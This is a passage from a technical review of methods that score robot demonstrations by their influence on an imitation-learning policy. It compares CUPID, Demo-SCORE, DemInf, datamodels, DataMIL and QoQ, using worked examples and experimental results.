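The demonstration marked 4 made the failed action more likely and the successful action less likely, and both effects count against it. The failed rollout alone gives the same scores as the failed and successful rollouts together, so CUPID can rank demonstrations without observing a success.

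To compare these scores with retraining, we need a rule for success. If any action below 1 succeeds, the policy succeeds half the time. The exact performance influences are then −2.4 for the 4 and +0.8 for each 0, so the estimates from the two rollouts had the right signs and roughly the right sizes. Deleting the 4 changes its weight by −¼, so *J* should rise by 0.60. Since *J* = 2*p* − 1, the predicted success rate rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Retraining on the three zeros gives *c* = 0 and a success rate of 84 per cent.

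The four scores add up to zero, as exact performance influences do in general, because the gradients of the demonstrations' losses cancel at the minimum. So unless all the scores are zero, some must be negative, even if the policy almost never fails and every recording is excellent. A negative score means that the policy would do slightly better with less weight on that demonstration, which doesn't imply that something is wrong with it.

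A failed rollout is also less informative when every rollout fails. If action 0 had failed too, its signed values would have been +3 for the 4 and −1 for each 0, and both averages would have been zero. The policy's actions scatter around its usual output, and over many rollouts the gradients of their log-probabilities average to zero. If every return is −1, the exact scores also average to zero. Zero is the correct average because *J* is at its lowest possible value, so a tiny change in the weights cannot raise it to first order.

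### Mixed-quality recordings in simulation

Agia and colleagues first tested CUPID on three tasks from RoboMimic, a simulated benchmark. In Lift, an arm picks up a cube. In Square, it fits a square nut over a peg. In Transport, two arms must work together. Operators of differing skill recorded 300 successful demonstrations of each task, and the benchmark labels them by quality, with three levels for Lift and Square and six for Transport. To test deletion, the researchers trained a diffusion policy on a random two thirds of the demonstrations. To test addition, they started with a random third and added demonstrations that each method selected from the rest. CUPID used 100 rollouts. The researchers trained about 500 policies in all, using three random seeds, and measured each policy's success rate over 500 rollouts spread across the last ten checkpoints.

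The benefit of deleting data varied by task. On Transport, policies trained on CUPID's selections did significantly better than the original policy. On Square, removing almost any demonstration lowered the success rate. On Lift, where a policy trained on all the data already succeeded every time, about 15 per cent of it was enough.

Quality labels were a poor guide to which demonstrations harm a policy. When an "oracle" deleted the demonstrations with the lowest labels first, the average label rose steadily, but the success rate fell on two of the three tasks. A clumsy recording can still show the policy a situation it would otherwise never have learned to handle.

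### A bin and a bookshelf

The researchers also tested CUPID on a real Franka arm. In the Figure-8 task, the arm had to loop a rope around a cleat. The 160 demonstrations came in four equal groups of decreasing quality, and the worse ones showed uneven progress and repeated attempts. The datasets for the other two tasks, TuckBox and Bookshelf, contained no clumsy demonstrations.

In the TuckBox experiment, sliding a bin became unreliable after the researchers changed the weight distribution inside it. Of the 120 demonstrations, 80 show sliding, and 40 show first picking the bin up and setting it down in front of the receptacle. In the Bookshelf experiment, the policy learned to pull a book out horizontally whenever the background was white. In 60 of the demonstrations, the book stands alone against a white background. In the other 60, another book lies on top, which requires a vertical pull,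 and only 20 of these have a white background. Every test used a white background.

For each task CUPID used 25 rollouts, and the researchers measured the retrained policy over another 25. They deleted 66 per cent of the training set in Figure-8 and TuckBox and 50 per cent in Bookshelf. Agia and colleagues report these success rates:

| Training data | Figure-8 | TuckBox | Bookshelf |
|---|---|---|---|
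| Before deletion | 36% | 0% | 44% |
| Random deletion | 32% | 44% | 48% |
| Demo-SCORE | 56% | not applicable | 44% |
| DemInf | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| CUPID | 72% | 84% | 84% |
| CUPID-Quality | 80% | 4% | 20% |
| Oracle | 84% | 88% | 96% |

The oracle here knew which demonstrations were better recordings or showed the more robust strategy. Adding data gave similar results. When CUPID chose a third of a pool of unused demonstrations to add to a smaller training set, success rose from 32 to 72 per cent on Figure-8 and from 0 to 88 per cent on TuckBox. Training on the curated datasets for these two tasks also improved the VLA π0, although CUPID had scored the demonstrations using a much smaller diffusion policy.

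With 25 rollouts, the 95 per cent interval is about 27 to 63 per cent for a success rate of 44 per cent, and about 65 to 94 per cent for a success rate of 84 per cent. The improvement on Bookshelf is therefore too large to attribute to chance in the rollouts. But the intervals do not account for differences between training runs, which were large in Cowling's study.

The random-removal control matters most for TuckBox, where deleting two thirds of the demonstrations at random raised success from 0 to 44 per cent, about half of CUPID's gain. Random deletion leaves the ratio of sliding to picking-up demonstrations about the same on average, so either this draw happened to change the ratio or the smaller dataset was enough by itself to change the policy's behavior.

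Agia and colleagues also charted which demonstrations each method deleted, which is better evidence about the scores than the success rates are. The TuckBox training set held roughly 72 demonstrations of sliding and 36 of picking up, the strategy that still worked. CUPID deleted about 51 of the sliding demonstrations and 21 of the picking-up ones. Sliding therefore made up 71 per cent of the deletions, compared with 67 per cent of the original set. A random draw would lean this far towards sliding about one time in seven. Sliding still made up 58 per cent of the remaining data, yet the new policy succeeded 84 per cent of the time. Apparently a small shift in the balance was enough to change which strategy the policy preferred. An investigator who treated every deleted demonstration as a cause of the failures would have been wrong about the 29 per cent that showed picking up.

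CUPID separated the two strategies much better when selecting demonstrations to add. Three quarters of those it selected (about 18 of 24) showed the picking-up strategy, compared with a third of the pool. Its deletions in Bookshelf were also clearly better than chance. They reduced the share of demonstrations that the researchers classed as spuriously correlated from a third of the training set to 14 per cent.

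### What the TuckBox scores measured

Before curation, every TuckBox rollout failed, so every return was −1. According to the derivation, the scores should then have been zero apart from sampling noise. Yet when CUPID added data, it selected demonstrations of picking up three times as often as demonstrations of sliding.

This is probably because CUPID uses *q* instead of the log-probability. The gradients of *q* need not average to zero over the policy's own actions. Because *q* appears on both sides of the formula, demonstrations whose gradients resemble those of the robot's actions also tend to have a positive influence on those actions. When every return is −1, the score measures how strongly a demonstration supports whatever the robot did, with the sign reversed. The robot always slid the bin, so the sliding demonstrations tended to score low.

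When selecting simulated demonstrations for a real robot, *TUCO* deliberately uses the opposite case, with only successful rollouts that all have a return of +1. It interprets the result as support for the successful behaviour instead of an effect on the return.

Measuring support for the observed behaviour made sense for TuckBox, because the robot's whole strategy was at fault. It would be less useful for a robot that does nearly everything right and then lets go too early, because demonstrations that taught the robot to approach and lift the part would also score lower for supporting what it did.

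### How two other methods chose the wrong demonstrations

Demo-SCORE, introduced in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025), also learns from rollouts, but it does not examine how a demonstration affected training. It runs the policy at several checkpoints and, for each checkpoint except the last, trains a small classifier to predict from the robot's state at one moment whether the rollout succeeded. It keeps the classifier that does best on the last checkpoint's rollouts, applies it to every state in a demonstration, and averages the predicted probabilities of success. If that average is below the classifier's average on its training rollouts, the demonstration is discarded.

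This works well when failures look different from successes because the robot is using a different strategy. On a simulated peg task, averaged over six mixtures of demonstrations, Demo-SCORE raised success from 79.9 to 94.4 per cent. On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, it raised success by almost 30 percentage points on average. In the one that involved picking up a marker pen, Demo-SCORE tended to discard demonstrations of gripping the pen by the edge of its cap, which the policy could not reproduce reliably.

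Demo-SCORE's classifier learns which features accompany failure, whether or not they cause it, which is probably why the stacked book misled it in Bookshelf. Demo-SCORE deleted half the training set, but none of the deleted demonstrations came from the group classed as spuriously correlated, so that group's share doubled from a third to two thirds. Demonstrations with a stacked book had also made up half the data, so Demo-SCORE may have deleted every example of the vertical pull, the motion the robot needed to learn. CUPID has some protection against this error because it starts from the robot's action. The robot pulled horizontally, and the demonstrations that made that pull more likely were those with the book standing alone.

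Demo-SCORE could not run on TuckBox because its classifier learns to distinguish successes from failures, and there were no successes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest a partial remedy, which is to train the classifier on the fraction of stages completed. Their first policy never finished a five-stage task of dispensing jellybeans into a cup. With this change, the new policy finished 20 per cent of the time.

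The comparison on the Franka arm was also somewhat unfavourable to Demo-SCORE. Agia and colleagues limited every method to 25 rollouts, so they took all of Demo-SCORE's from one checkpoint, using 20 to train the classifier and 5 to check it. Chen and colleagues had used at least 20 rollouts from each of five checkpoints on their real robot. In their simulated peg task, omitting the check against another checkpoint reduced average success from 94.4 to 88.5 per cent. More rollouts might have improved Demo-SCORE's result on Figure-8, but on Bookshelf they would probably have strengthened the classifier's association between stacked books and failure.

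DemInf uses no rollouts. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score demonstrations by the mutual information between states *S* and actions *A*, which measures how much knowing the state helps to predict the action:

$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A\mid S).$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term rewards variety in the actions across the dataset, and the second penalises actions that are hard to predict from the state. The researchers compress states and short chunks of actions into a few numbers each. For each moment, they find the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in both state and action, then count the other states and the other actions within that distance. A moment scores high if operators acted alike in similar states, because the neighbours are close and the counts are small. If they acted differently,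 the search reaches further and takes in many more states, so the score is low. A demonstration's score is the average over its moments.

DemInf's score agrees well with people's judgements of quality. On RoboMimic's Can task, in which an arm moves a can between bins, training on the demonstrations DemInf selected beat training on all of them by over 10 per cent. Hejna and colleagues also tested it on a Franka arm, using demonstrations half of which contained deliberate mistakes such as dropped objects or jerky motion. They warn that the method can give high scores to predictable data in which the robot makes no progress, such as long pauses.

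Selecting demonstrations for predictability failed in TuckBox. Sliding is one smooth motion, whereas picking up the bin takes more steps and varies more between recordings. DemInf therefore rated picking up lower, and 97 per cent of the demonstrations it kept showed sliding. The policy trained on them failed every time. In Bookshelf, DemInf similarly rated the simpler horizontal pull higher, and the share of spuriously correlated demonstrations rose to 61 per cent.

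### How many rollouts the ranking needs

The estimate of the gradient of *J* is the one used in REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm known for high variance. The variance comes from giving every action in a rollout the same return. If the robot fails because of one bad grip, the other actions in that rollout also get a return of −1.

The one-parameter policy shows how quickly this noise builds up. Suppose it takes 100 actions in each rollout, with fresh noise in each action, but only one of them decides the outcome. The true gradient of *J* is still −0.8. The other 99 actions contribute nothing on average, but they raise the standard deviation of a single rollout's estimate to about 10. With 25 rollouts, the standard error is 2 and the estimate has the wrong sign about a third of the time. A wrong sign reverses the ranking of the demonstrations. This happens about a fifth of the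 time with 100 rollouts and less than 1 per cent of the time with 1,000.

In practice, the results settled after fewer rollouts than this example suggests. Agia and colleagues repeated the RoboMimic scoring with 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 rollouts and compared the average quality label of the demonstrations that CUPID kept. On Lift and Square, this average changed little after 25 to 50 rollouts. On Transport, the hardest task and the one where curation helped most, it kept changing until somewhere between 50 and 100. A stable average shows that more rollouts would not have changed the overall quality of the selection, but it does not show that the order of individual demonstrations had settled or was correct.

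The choice of returns also affects the noise. Agia and colleagues say that CUPID works with a return of 0 for failures instead of −1, but that it may then need more rollouts because the failed ones contribute nothing to the scores. They suggest using variance-reduction methods from reinforcement learning. The usual method is to subtract the average return from each rollout's return. For the arm that succeeds in 70 of 100 rollouts, the average is 0.40, so a success would count as +0.6 and a failure as −1.4. These adjusted returns sum to zero, so lifts that were the same in successes and failures would no longer raise or lower the scores of the demonstrations that taught the arm to lift. In TuckBox, though, every return equalled the average, so subtracting it would have reduced every score to zero.

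### A quality score that helped and hurt

Agia and colleagues tried to offset the noise with a second score that ignores the outcome:

$$\Psi_{\text{qual}}(\xi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\tau}\Big[\max_{(s',a')\in\tau}\,\min_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a \;-\; \min_{(s',a')\in\tau}\,\max_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\Big].$$

For each of the robot's actions, the inner minimum picks out the demonstrated moment that most discourages it, and the inner maximum picks out the moment that most encourages it. A demonstration gets a low score if it contains strong influences in both directions for every one of the robot's actions. The idea is that erratic recordings have erratic influences. CUPID-Quality rescales both scores to between 0 and 1 and averages them.

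On RoboMimic, this combination produced the best policies of any method and beat the oracle in three of five comparisons. On Transport, it exceeded the success rate of the original diffusion policy with less than a third of the demonstrations and a tenth of the parameters. It also scored higher than plain CUPID on Figure-8, with 80 per cent against 72 when deleting data and 76 against 72 when adding it, but these are differences of only two rollouts and one rollout out of 25.

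On the other two tasks, using the quality score lowered success sharply. Success on TuckBox was 4 per cent when deleting data, against 84 for plain CUPID, and 16 per cent when adding it, against 88. Of the TuckBox demonstrations selected for addition, 96 per cent showed sliding. Success on Bookshelf was 20 per cent, worse than with random deletion. The quality score, like DemInf, relies on the assumption that the harmful demonstrations are the untidy ones. That was false in TuckBox and Bookshelf, and someone investigating a failure would have to know whether it was true of their own task before using the score.

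### Predicted and actual effects

All of these experiments test whether a policy improves after CUPID changes its training data. None compares the size of a predicted change with the size of the change after retraining, as we could for the one-parameter policy, where the predicted success rate was 80 per cent and the actual rate was 84. The appendices to the CUPID paper contain further results on data quality, numbers of rollouts and π0, but no such comparison, and Agia's later dissertation lists none in its appendix on the method. The only leave-one-out evidence that Agia and colleagues offer is the result for *q* in image generators, which concerns the loss on an image and involves no rollouts or returns.

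## What do datamodels learn from training on many subsets of the data?

A datamodel is a simple formula that predicts a policy's performance from the list of demonstrations in its training set. To fit one, researchers train many policies on different random subsets of the data, record how well each performs, and find the formula that best predicts those results. This basic method needs no gradients, because it uses only the results of training.

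Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, introduced the idea for image classifiers, using a linear formula. If *S* is the subset, the predicted performance is

$$\hat f(S)=\beta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i .$$

The constant *β*₀ is the prediction when none of the demonstrations is present, and *β_i*, the attribution score of demonstration *i*, is the amount that demonstration adds. A positive score means the demonstration helps, so deleting it should lower performance by *β_i*. The formula uses only whether each demonstration was in the subset, not what the demonstration shows.

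### Three demonstrations and four training runs

Suppose 147 of the 150 demonstrations of lifting the metal part always stay in the training set, and only the other three, A, B and C, vary. Four training runs give these results:

| Present | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A | 60% |
| B | 50% |
| C | 85% |
| A, B and C | 55% |

The formula has four unknowns, so four results determine it. Adding the first three rows gives 3*β*₀ + *β*_A + *β*_B + *β*_C = 195, and the last row gives *β*₀ + *β*_A + *β*_B + *β*_C = 55. Subtracting gives 2*β*₀ = 140, so *β*₀ = 70. The coefficients are then −10 for A, −20 for B and +15 for C. For a policy trained with A and C but not B, the datamodel predicts 70 − 10 + 15 = 75 per cent. Nobody has trained that policy yet, so training it would test the prediction.

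Measured success rates are noisy, so in practice researchers train many more policies than there are unknowns and fit the coefficients by least squares. Random subsets require fewer rollouts than separate deletions because every policy's result helps estimate every coefficient. Measuring all 150 deletions separately, to a standard error of one percentage point, would take about 4,200 rollouts for each of 151 policies, or more than 600,000 in all. If each policy were trained on a random half of the data, roughly 570 policies with 20 rollouts each would give the same standard error for every coefficient, or about 11,000 rollouts in all. These figures assume success rates near 70 per cent and ignore differences between training seeds, which would raise both totals.

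### When the effects do not add up

A linear formula has no term for what two demonstrations do together. Suppose A and B show the same careless grip, and the policy learns it from either one. Or suppose A reaches for the part from the left and B from the right, and a policy trained on both averages the two motions. If C has no effect, the best linear fits over all the subsets are as follows:

| Present | Same grip: actual | Same grip: predicted | Opposite sides: actual | Opposite sides: predicted |
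|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 90% | 82.5% | 50% | 65% |
| A only | 60% | 67.5% | 80% | 65% |
| B only | 60% | 67.5% | 80% | 65% |
| Both | 60% | 52.5% | 50% | 65% |

When the two demonstrations share a grip, each gets a coefficient of −15. The datamodel correctly predicts that deleting both raises success by 30 points, but wrongly predicts that deleting only A raises it by 15. When they reach from opposite sides, both coefficients are zero, although deleting either one from the full set would raise success by 30 points. More training runs would not help, because the formula has no term for the pair. Adding one would fix this example, but 150 demonstrations make 11,175 pairs.

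The coefficients also depend on subset size. If each demonstration enters a subset with probability *p*, the coefficient for the shared grip is −30(1 − *p*), which is −27 at *p* = 0.1 and −3 at *p* = 0.9. In large subsets, the other copy is usually present, so removing one makes little difference. The coefficient for reaching from opposite sides is 30(1 − 2*p*), which changes sign, from +24 at *p* = 0.1 to −24 at *p* = 0.9. A coefficient therefore describes a demonstration's average effect in subsets of a particular size.

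Drawing on examples and simulations, Ilyas and colleagues similarly suggest that small subsets reveal the effects of large groups of similar training items, while large subsets better isolate the few items on which an unusual prediction depends. An investigator asking what would happen without demonstration 37 wants to know its effect when nearly all the other data is present, which favours large subsets. But if each subset omits only a tenth of the data, each training run provides less information about any one demonstration.

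### Testing the linear formula on image classifiers

Linear datamodels worked far better on image classifiers than these examples might suggest. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 small training images. For each test image, they recorded the classifier's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. They used the margin because recording only whether the classifier was right discards information about its confidence and suits linear regression poorly. To test the datamodels on new subsets, they trained 100 classifiers on each subset and averaged their margins. The predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with these averages.

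The datamodels also predicted the effects of deliberate removals. The researchers removed groups of 10 to 1,280 training images, chosen in several ways for each test image, and retrained. Predicted and actual changes in the margin had a correlation of 0.96. They then used datamodels to look for small groups whose removal would make classifiers misclassify a test image. For a fifth of the 300 test images they examined, removing fewer than 40 training images was enough.

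Fitting so many coefficients required a penalty that pushes most of them towards zero. Without it, datamodels fitted to 300,000 classifiers predicted worse than datamodels fitted to 10,000 with a well-chosen penalty. The researchers also admit that they have very little justification for expecting a linear formula to capture the training of a deep network. In experiments, the formula successfully predicted the margins of those image classifiers, but it might not predict a robot's success rate, which depends on a long sequence of actions.

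A datamodel also describes a training procedure rather than a particular trained model. If one policy drops parts because of an unlucky random seed, a datamodel fitted to hundreds of other policies may not reflect the problem.

### Choosing old data for a new task

*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2026) adapted datamodels to robot imitation learning. It starts with a large collection of existing demonstrations, mostly of other tasks, and a few demonstrations of a target task. It scores the existing data by how much they help with the target task, then selects the highest-scoring part for training.

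DataMIL has two ways to estimate the scores. One, the regression estimator, follows the original method of training policies on random subsets and fitting a linear formula. On Meta-World, a simulated benchmark of 50 manipulation tasks, Dass and colleagues trained 10,000 policies, each on a random subset that included each item with probability 0.1. The policies were small networks that received the simulator's state instead of camera images, so training them all took about eight hours on eight graphics cards. The same 10,000 policies served for all 50 tasks, so the training time averaged one or two hours on a single card per task.

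Subsets of this size suit the selection problem, because the researchers intended to keep only a tenth of the data. They are less suitable for predicting how deleting a single demonstration would affect a policy trained on everything. In the example of reaching from opposite sides, the coefficients at *p* = 0.1 would even have the wrong sign for that prediction.

### Differentiating through training

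For larger policies, training thousands of copies is impractical. The metagradient estimator instead calculates how the result of training changes as each item's weight changes. Each weight *w_i* starts at 1, and setting it to 0 deletes the item. Let *M* be the measure of performance and *M*(*w*) its value after training with weights *w*. Then

$$M(w)\approx M(\mathbf 1)+\sum_i \frac{\partial M}{\partial w_i}(w_i-1).$$

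This is a linear datamodel with the derivatives as its coefficients. To calculate them, the method follows the effect of each weight through training. With plain gradient descent and learning rate *η*, one step is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell(\xi_i;\theta_t).$$

Differentiating with respect to *w_i* and then setting all the weights to 1 gives

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dw_i}=(I-\eta H_t)\frac{d\theta_t}{dw_i}-\frac{\eta}{n}\nabla\ell(\xi_i;\theta_t),$$

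where *H_t* is the Hessian of the training loss at step *t*. The last term is the item's direct push on the parameters at this step. The term before it carries forward the item's earlier pushes, which later training may have weakened or strengthened. After the final step, the dot product with the gradient of *M* gives the score.

For example, the constant policy trained on the actions 0, 0, 0 and 4 moves from *c* = 0 to 0.5 and then 0.75 in two steps with *η* = ½. The derivative of *c* with respect to the weight on the 4 is 0.5 after the first step. The second step halves that and adds 0.4375, for a total of 0.6875. So the metagradient predicts that deleting the 4 would lower *c* by 0.6875. Repeating the two steps without the 4 leaves *c* at 0, a drop of 0.75. The prediction is off, even though the derivative is exact, because deletion is too large a change for a linear approximation to predict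 perfectly. If training continues to the minimum, the derivative approaches 0.75, which matches the influence function's estimate.

Metagradients therefore do not require training to reach a minimum or the Hessian to have an inverse. Their main drawback is storage, because the calculation works backwards from the final policy and needs every intermediate version of it. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) reduces the storage with an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves a few versions and recreates the others by repeating parts of training. If a run of 1,000 steps is divided into ten segments, and each segment into ten again until single steps remain, REPLAY would store roughly 30 versions instead of 1,000 but need about four times the training computation. Each repetition must use the same data order and make every other random choice the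 same way.

DataMIL calculates metagradients over only the last 100 training steps, out of 2,100 in one set of experiments and 5,100 in another, because Dass and colleagues considered following all of training too computationally demanding. In the constant policy, counting only the last step would give 0.4375 instead of 0.6875, because it leaves out the first step's contribution. DataMIL's scores could miss a demonstration that taught the policy a grip early in training and had little effect later.

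The method calculates metagradients over 20 or 30 rounds, using their signs after each round to choose the items for the next. It then averages the metagradients, and the researchers found these averages more reliable than a single calculation. An item's final score therefore combines its effects in several different training sets.

### Held-out loss instead of rollouts

Both estimators need a measure of performance. Rollouts would be expensive for the regression estimator, since even ten 30-second rollouts of each of 10,000 policies would occupy a real robot for 35 days. The metagradient estimator also requires a measure that it can differentiate. CUPID estimates the gradient it needs from rollouts, but DataMIL avoids rollouts altogether by using held-out loss on demonstrations of the target task:

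$$\hat M(\pi)=-\frac{1}{|D_{\text{target}}|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D_{\text{target}}}\ell(s,a;\pi).$$

Because of the minus sign, a higher value is better. For a diffusion policy, *ℓ* is the ordinary denoising loss, so an item scores well if training on it makes the policy better at reproducing the target demonstrations.

Cowling's policy with the lowest held-out loss almost never succeeded, so using held-out loss in place of success in rollouts could easily select the wrong data. Dass and colleagues acknowledge that held-out loss is often a noisy predictor of success, and they tested the substitution on Meta-World's pick-place-wall task. They used regression to fit one datamodel to success in rollouts and another to held-out loss, and calculated a third set of scores from metagradients of the held-out loss. For each set of scores, they then trained a policy on the top tenth of the data. Selecting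 by loss instead of rollouts reduced success only marginally, and using metagradients instead of regression reduced it slightly more. Policies trained on the selected data succeeded about seven times as often as a policy trained on all the data. A policy trained only on the target demonstrations almost always failed.

The researchers repeated the comparison between loss and rollouts on three more Meta-World tasks, again using regression, and found only a small drop. This is good evidence that held-out loss can be used to select useful data from this collection. But the collection mixed expert demonstrations with poor attempts by a partly trained agent, so the selection may not have needed very accurate scores. The test also compared the policies trained on each selection, not the scores of individual demonstrations.

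Later results are less consistent. In *GUILD*, Dass, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used metagradients of held-out loss to decide which new demonstrations to collect. For three simulated target tasks, they compared each collected dataset's average score with the success rate of a policy trained on that dataset. The rank correlations were 0.75, 0.78 and −0.23. In the task with the negative correlation, success rates varied little between datasets, which makes any ranking harder to detect. Still, on a real robot, using the scores to help choose tasks improved average performance by about 25 per cent over collecting evenly from tasks that a vision-language model had proposed.

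Held-out loss weights every moment of a demonstration equally, although a small error just before a grasp can matter more than a large one in free space. On the LIBERO benchmark, Dass and colleagues found that doubling the weight of moments just before a grasp significantly improved the selection. Choosing such weights requires knowing in advance which moments are important.

### Why group time steps into clusters?

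A score for a single time step is very noisy, because the step appears only a few times in training and barely changes the result. DataMIL therefore divides the data into clusters and scores each cluster as a unit. A cluster can be a short stretch of a demonstration or the whole demonstration.

If the noise in each step's score were independent, averaging 15 steps would reduce it to about a quarter, and averaging 300 would reduce it to about a seventeenth. But large clusters can hide a harmful stretch. Suppose a demonstration lasts 300 steps, and 19 of its 15-step clusters each score +1, while the one containing a careless grip scores −10. The whole demonstration scores +9, so DataMIL would probably keep all of it.

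Dass and colleagues compared clusters of 15 steps, 30 steps and whole demonstrations on five LIBERO tasks, and the 15-step clusters produced the best policies. They used whole demonstrations for a much larger collection, where each item is used less often in a fixed amount of training and its score is noisier. An investigator looking for the source of a bad grip would also prefer short clusters, but their scores are the least reliable.

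### Results in simulation

In the main Meta-World experiment, Dass and colleagues combined 4,000 scripted expert runs with a million steps of exploration by an agent that succeeded 21 per cent of the time. They had five demonstrations of each target task and used the regression estimator to select a tenth of the data. Averaged over the 50 tasks and three training seeds, DataMIL's success rate was 10 per cent higher than the best competing method's.

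The competing methods selected data by its similarity to the target demonstrations. For pick-place-wall, the methods that compared states chose relevant kinds of task but included many poor attempts. Those that compared actions excluded more of the poor attempts but included irrelevant tasks. DataMIL mostly avoided both errors, which is the clearest advantage of selecting data by its effect on the policy instead of by similarity.

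On LIBERO, the advantage was much smaller. The targets were ten long household tasks with five demonstrations each, and the existing data were 4,500 human demonstrations of 90 other tasks. The researchers used metagradients to select a tenth of the data, then fine-tuned Octo, a pretrained diffusion policy that takes images and instructions. Half of the training examples came from the target demonstrations. Each success rate comes from five training seeds with 50 rollouts per seed.

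| Training data in addition to the target demonstrations | Average success on LIBERO |
|---|---|
| None | 21.5% |
| All existing data | 27.7% |
| Similar actions | 30.5% |
| STRAP (similar images over short stretches) | 35.0% |
| FlowRetrieval (similar motion in the images) | 35.4% |
| Behavior Retrieval (similar states and actions) | 36.4% |
| DataMIL | 37.8% |

DataMIL had the highest average but was the best method on only two of the ten tasks. It led Behavior Retrieval by 1.4 percentage points, which is less than one standard error if the spreads reported for each task are standard deviations over the five seeds. The comparison shows that selecting data helps, but it doesn't show that selecting with datamodels works better than selecting by similarity when all the recordings use the same robot and camera view.

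On the five LIBERO tasks used for these checks, DataMIL substantially outperformed two similarity methods when each selected 5 or 10 per cent of the data, but all three performed about equally from 20 per cent upwards. Dass and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the percentage other than training policies at several values. They also trained the all-data policy for two and four times as long. Its average success went from 43.4 per cent to 44.1 and then 38.4 per cent, so too little training does not explain its poor results.

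### Results on real robots

For the real-robot experiments, Dass and colleagues selected data from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of datasets that many laboratories recorded in different rooms with different robots and cameras, and that contained none of the target tasks. They used metagradients to score whole demonstrations and selected between 0.5 and 1 per cent of the data. During scoring, they added half of the target demonstrations to the training data to make training more relevant to the target, and measured the held-out loss on the other half.

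Three experiments used a Franka arm, and the fourth used Tiago, a robot absent from the existing data. Droid-Multitask combined putting bread in a bowl, putting a napkin in a drawer and a third task involving a drawer. The random control used the same amount of existing data as DataMIL.

| Experiment | Target demonstrations | Trials | Target data only | Random selection | Best similarity method | DataMIL |
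|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka-Ball | 10 | 14 | 21.4% | 35.7% | 57.1% | 50.0% |
| Franka-Pouch | 30 | 17 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 41.2% | 70.6% |
| Tiago-Sink | 20 | 39 | 33.3% | 43.6% | 46.2% | 64.1% |
| Droid-Multitask | 40 | 32 | 9.4% | 26.6% | 50.0% | 59.4% |

STRAP was ahead on Franka-Ball by one success in 14 trials, and DataMIL won the other three comparisons. Counting partial successes in Droid-Multitask as half, DataMIL's policies had 63 successes over all 102 trials, compared with 44 for policies trained on FlowRetrieval's selections and 33.5 for those trained on random selections. The gap between DataMIL and random selection is too large to attribute to chance in the rollouts, but each result comes from a single training seed, so some of the gap could reflect luck in training.

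The selections also show that visual similarity is a poor guide to influence. For the Tiago robot, DataMIL chose demonstrations from robots that looked quite different but also worked on a tabletop seen from the robot's own viewpoint. The highest- and lowest-scoring demonstrations often looked alike and came from the same robot or dataset. Dass and colleagues suggest that this is because recordings of similar scenes can contain different actions, the same reason Jeong and colleagues gave.

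### From helpful data to a failed run

DataMIL scores existing data by how much it would help a policy learn a task. The calculation uses nothing from a failed run, so if the arm drops a part in its twelfth rollout, the scores are the same as if it had placed the part correctly. A demonstration may score badly because it worsens the policy's predictions while the arm moves through empty space, which might have nothing to do with the drop.

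Both estimators could work with a measure closer to the failure. With regression, an investigator could record how often each policy drops the part, and the coefficients would estimate each demonstration's effect on that rate. With metagradients, the investigator could use a measure based on the failed run's actions, as CUPID does. Dass and colleagues tested neither approach. The first would require rollouts of every policy, and the second would still need to account for the run's outcome.

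The methods also differ from CUPID's influence functions in what they cost and assume:

| | Regression estimator | Metagradient estimator | CUPID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training needed for scores | 10,000 small policies on Meta-World | 20 or 30 rounds, with metagradients typically making training 3 to 5 times slower | One policy, plus about as much computation again for scoring |
| Rollouts needed for scores | None with held-out loss | None with held-out loss | 25 on a real robot, 100 in simulation |
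| Trusted target demonstrations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main mathematical assumption | Effects add up | Training is differentiable, and small changes in weight predict deletions | Training is near a minimum, and the approximate curvature is adequate |

Metagradients avoid rollouts but still require a lot of computation. Scoring took 16 to 20 hours on four graphics cards for LIBERO, and three to four days on four larger cards for the 300,000 demonstrations in Open X-Embodiment. This computation needs no human supervision, whereas someone usually has to reset the scene after a rollout on a real robot.

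The most useful precedent for diagnosis is a search that Ilyas and colleagues ran on image classifiers. They used a datamodel to propose a group of training images, removed the group, and retrained several classifiers to see whether the prediction changed. For over 90 per cent of the 300 test images, removing the proposed group did cause an error. An investigator could test a group of suspect demonstrations in the same way, by training a few new policies without them and counting how often each one drops the part.

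## Can demonstrations be scored without running the robot?

Software can score demonstrations without rollouts if the developers supply a small set of demonstrations they trust. For each demonstration in the training set, the software estimates how training on it would change the policy, then checks whether that change would bring the policy's actions closer to those in the trusted demonstrations.

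Rollouts on a real robot are slow and sometimes dangerous. For example, measuring how often a policy drops parts requires letting it drop them, which may damage the parts or hurt someone nearby. DataMIL avoids rollouts by using held-out loss, but it takes a lot of computation. Like DataMIL, three newer methods depend on trusted demonstrations, but they need much less computation.

### Comparing gradients with trusted ones

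Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, define a good demonstration as one that reduces the policy's loss on the trusted set. Their method, QoQ, leaves out the Hessian, as TracIn does, and scales every gradient to length 1. If *V* is the trusted set, a demonstration *ξ* with *T* moments has the score

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\;\max_{(s',a')\in V}\; g(s',a')^{\top}g(s,a), \qquad g(s,a)=\frac{\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)}{\lVert\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\rVert}.$$

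Each product is a cosine between −1 and 1. It is positive when a small training step on the demonstrated moment would also make the trusted action more likely.

For each demonstrated moment, QoQ keeps only the highest cosine with any trusted moment, because most trusted moments are irrelevant to the demonstrated one. If only one of ten trusted moments shows a grip, a well-demonstrated grip might have a cosine of 0.9 with that moment and 0 with the other nine. The average is 0.09, which noise could easily hide, while the maximum is 0.9. But taking the maximum discards evidence of harm. A careless grip might have a cosine of −0.9 with the trusted grip and 0 with the rest, so its maximum is 0, the same as for a moment that has nothing to do with the task.

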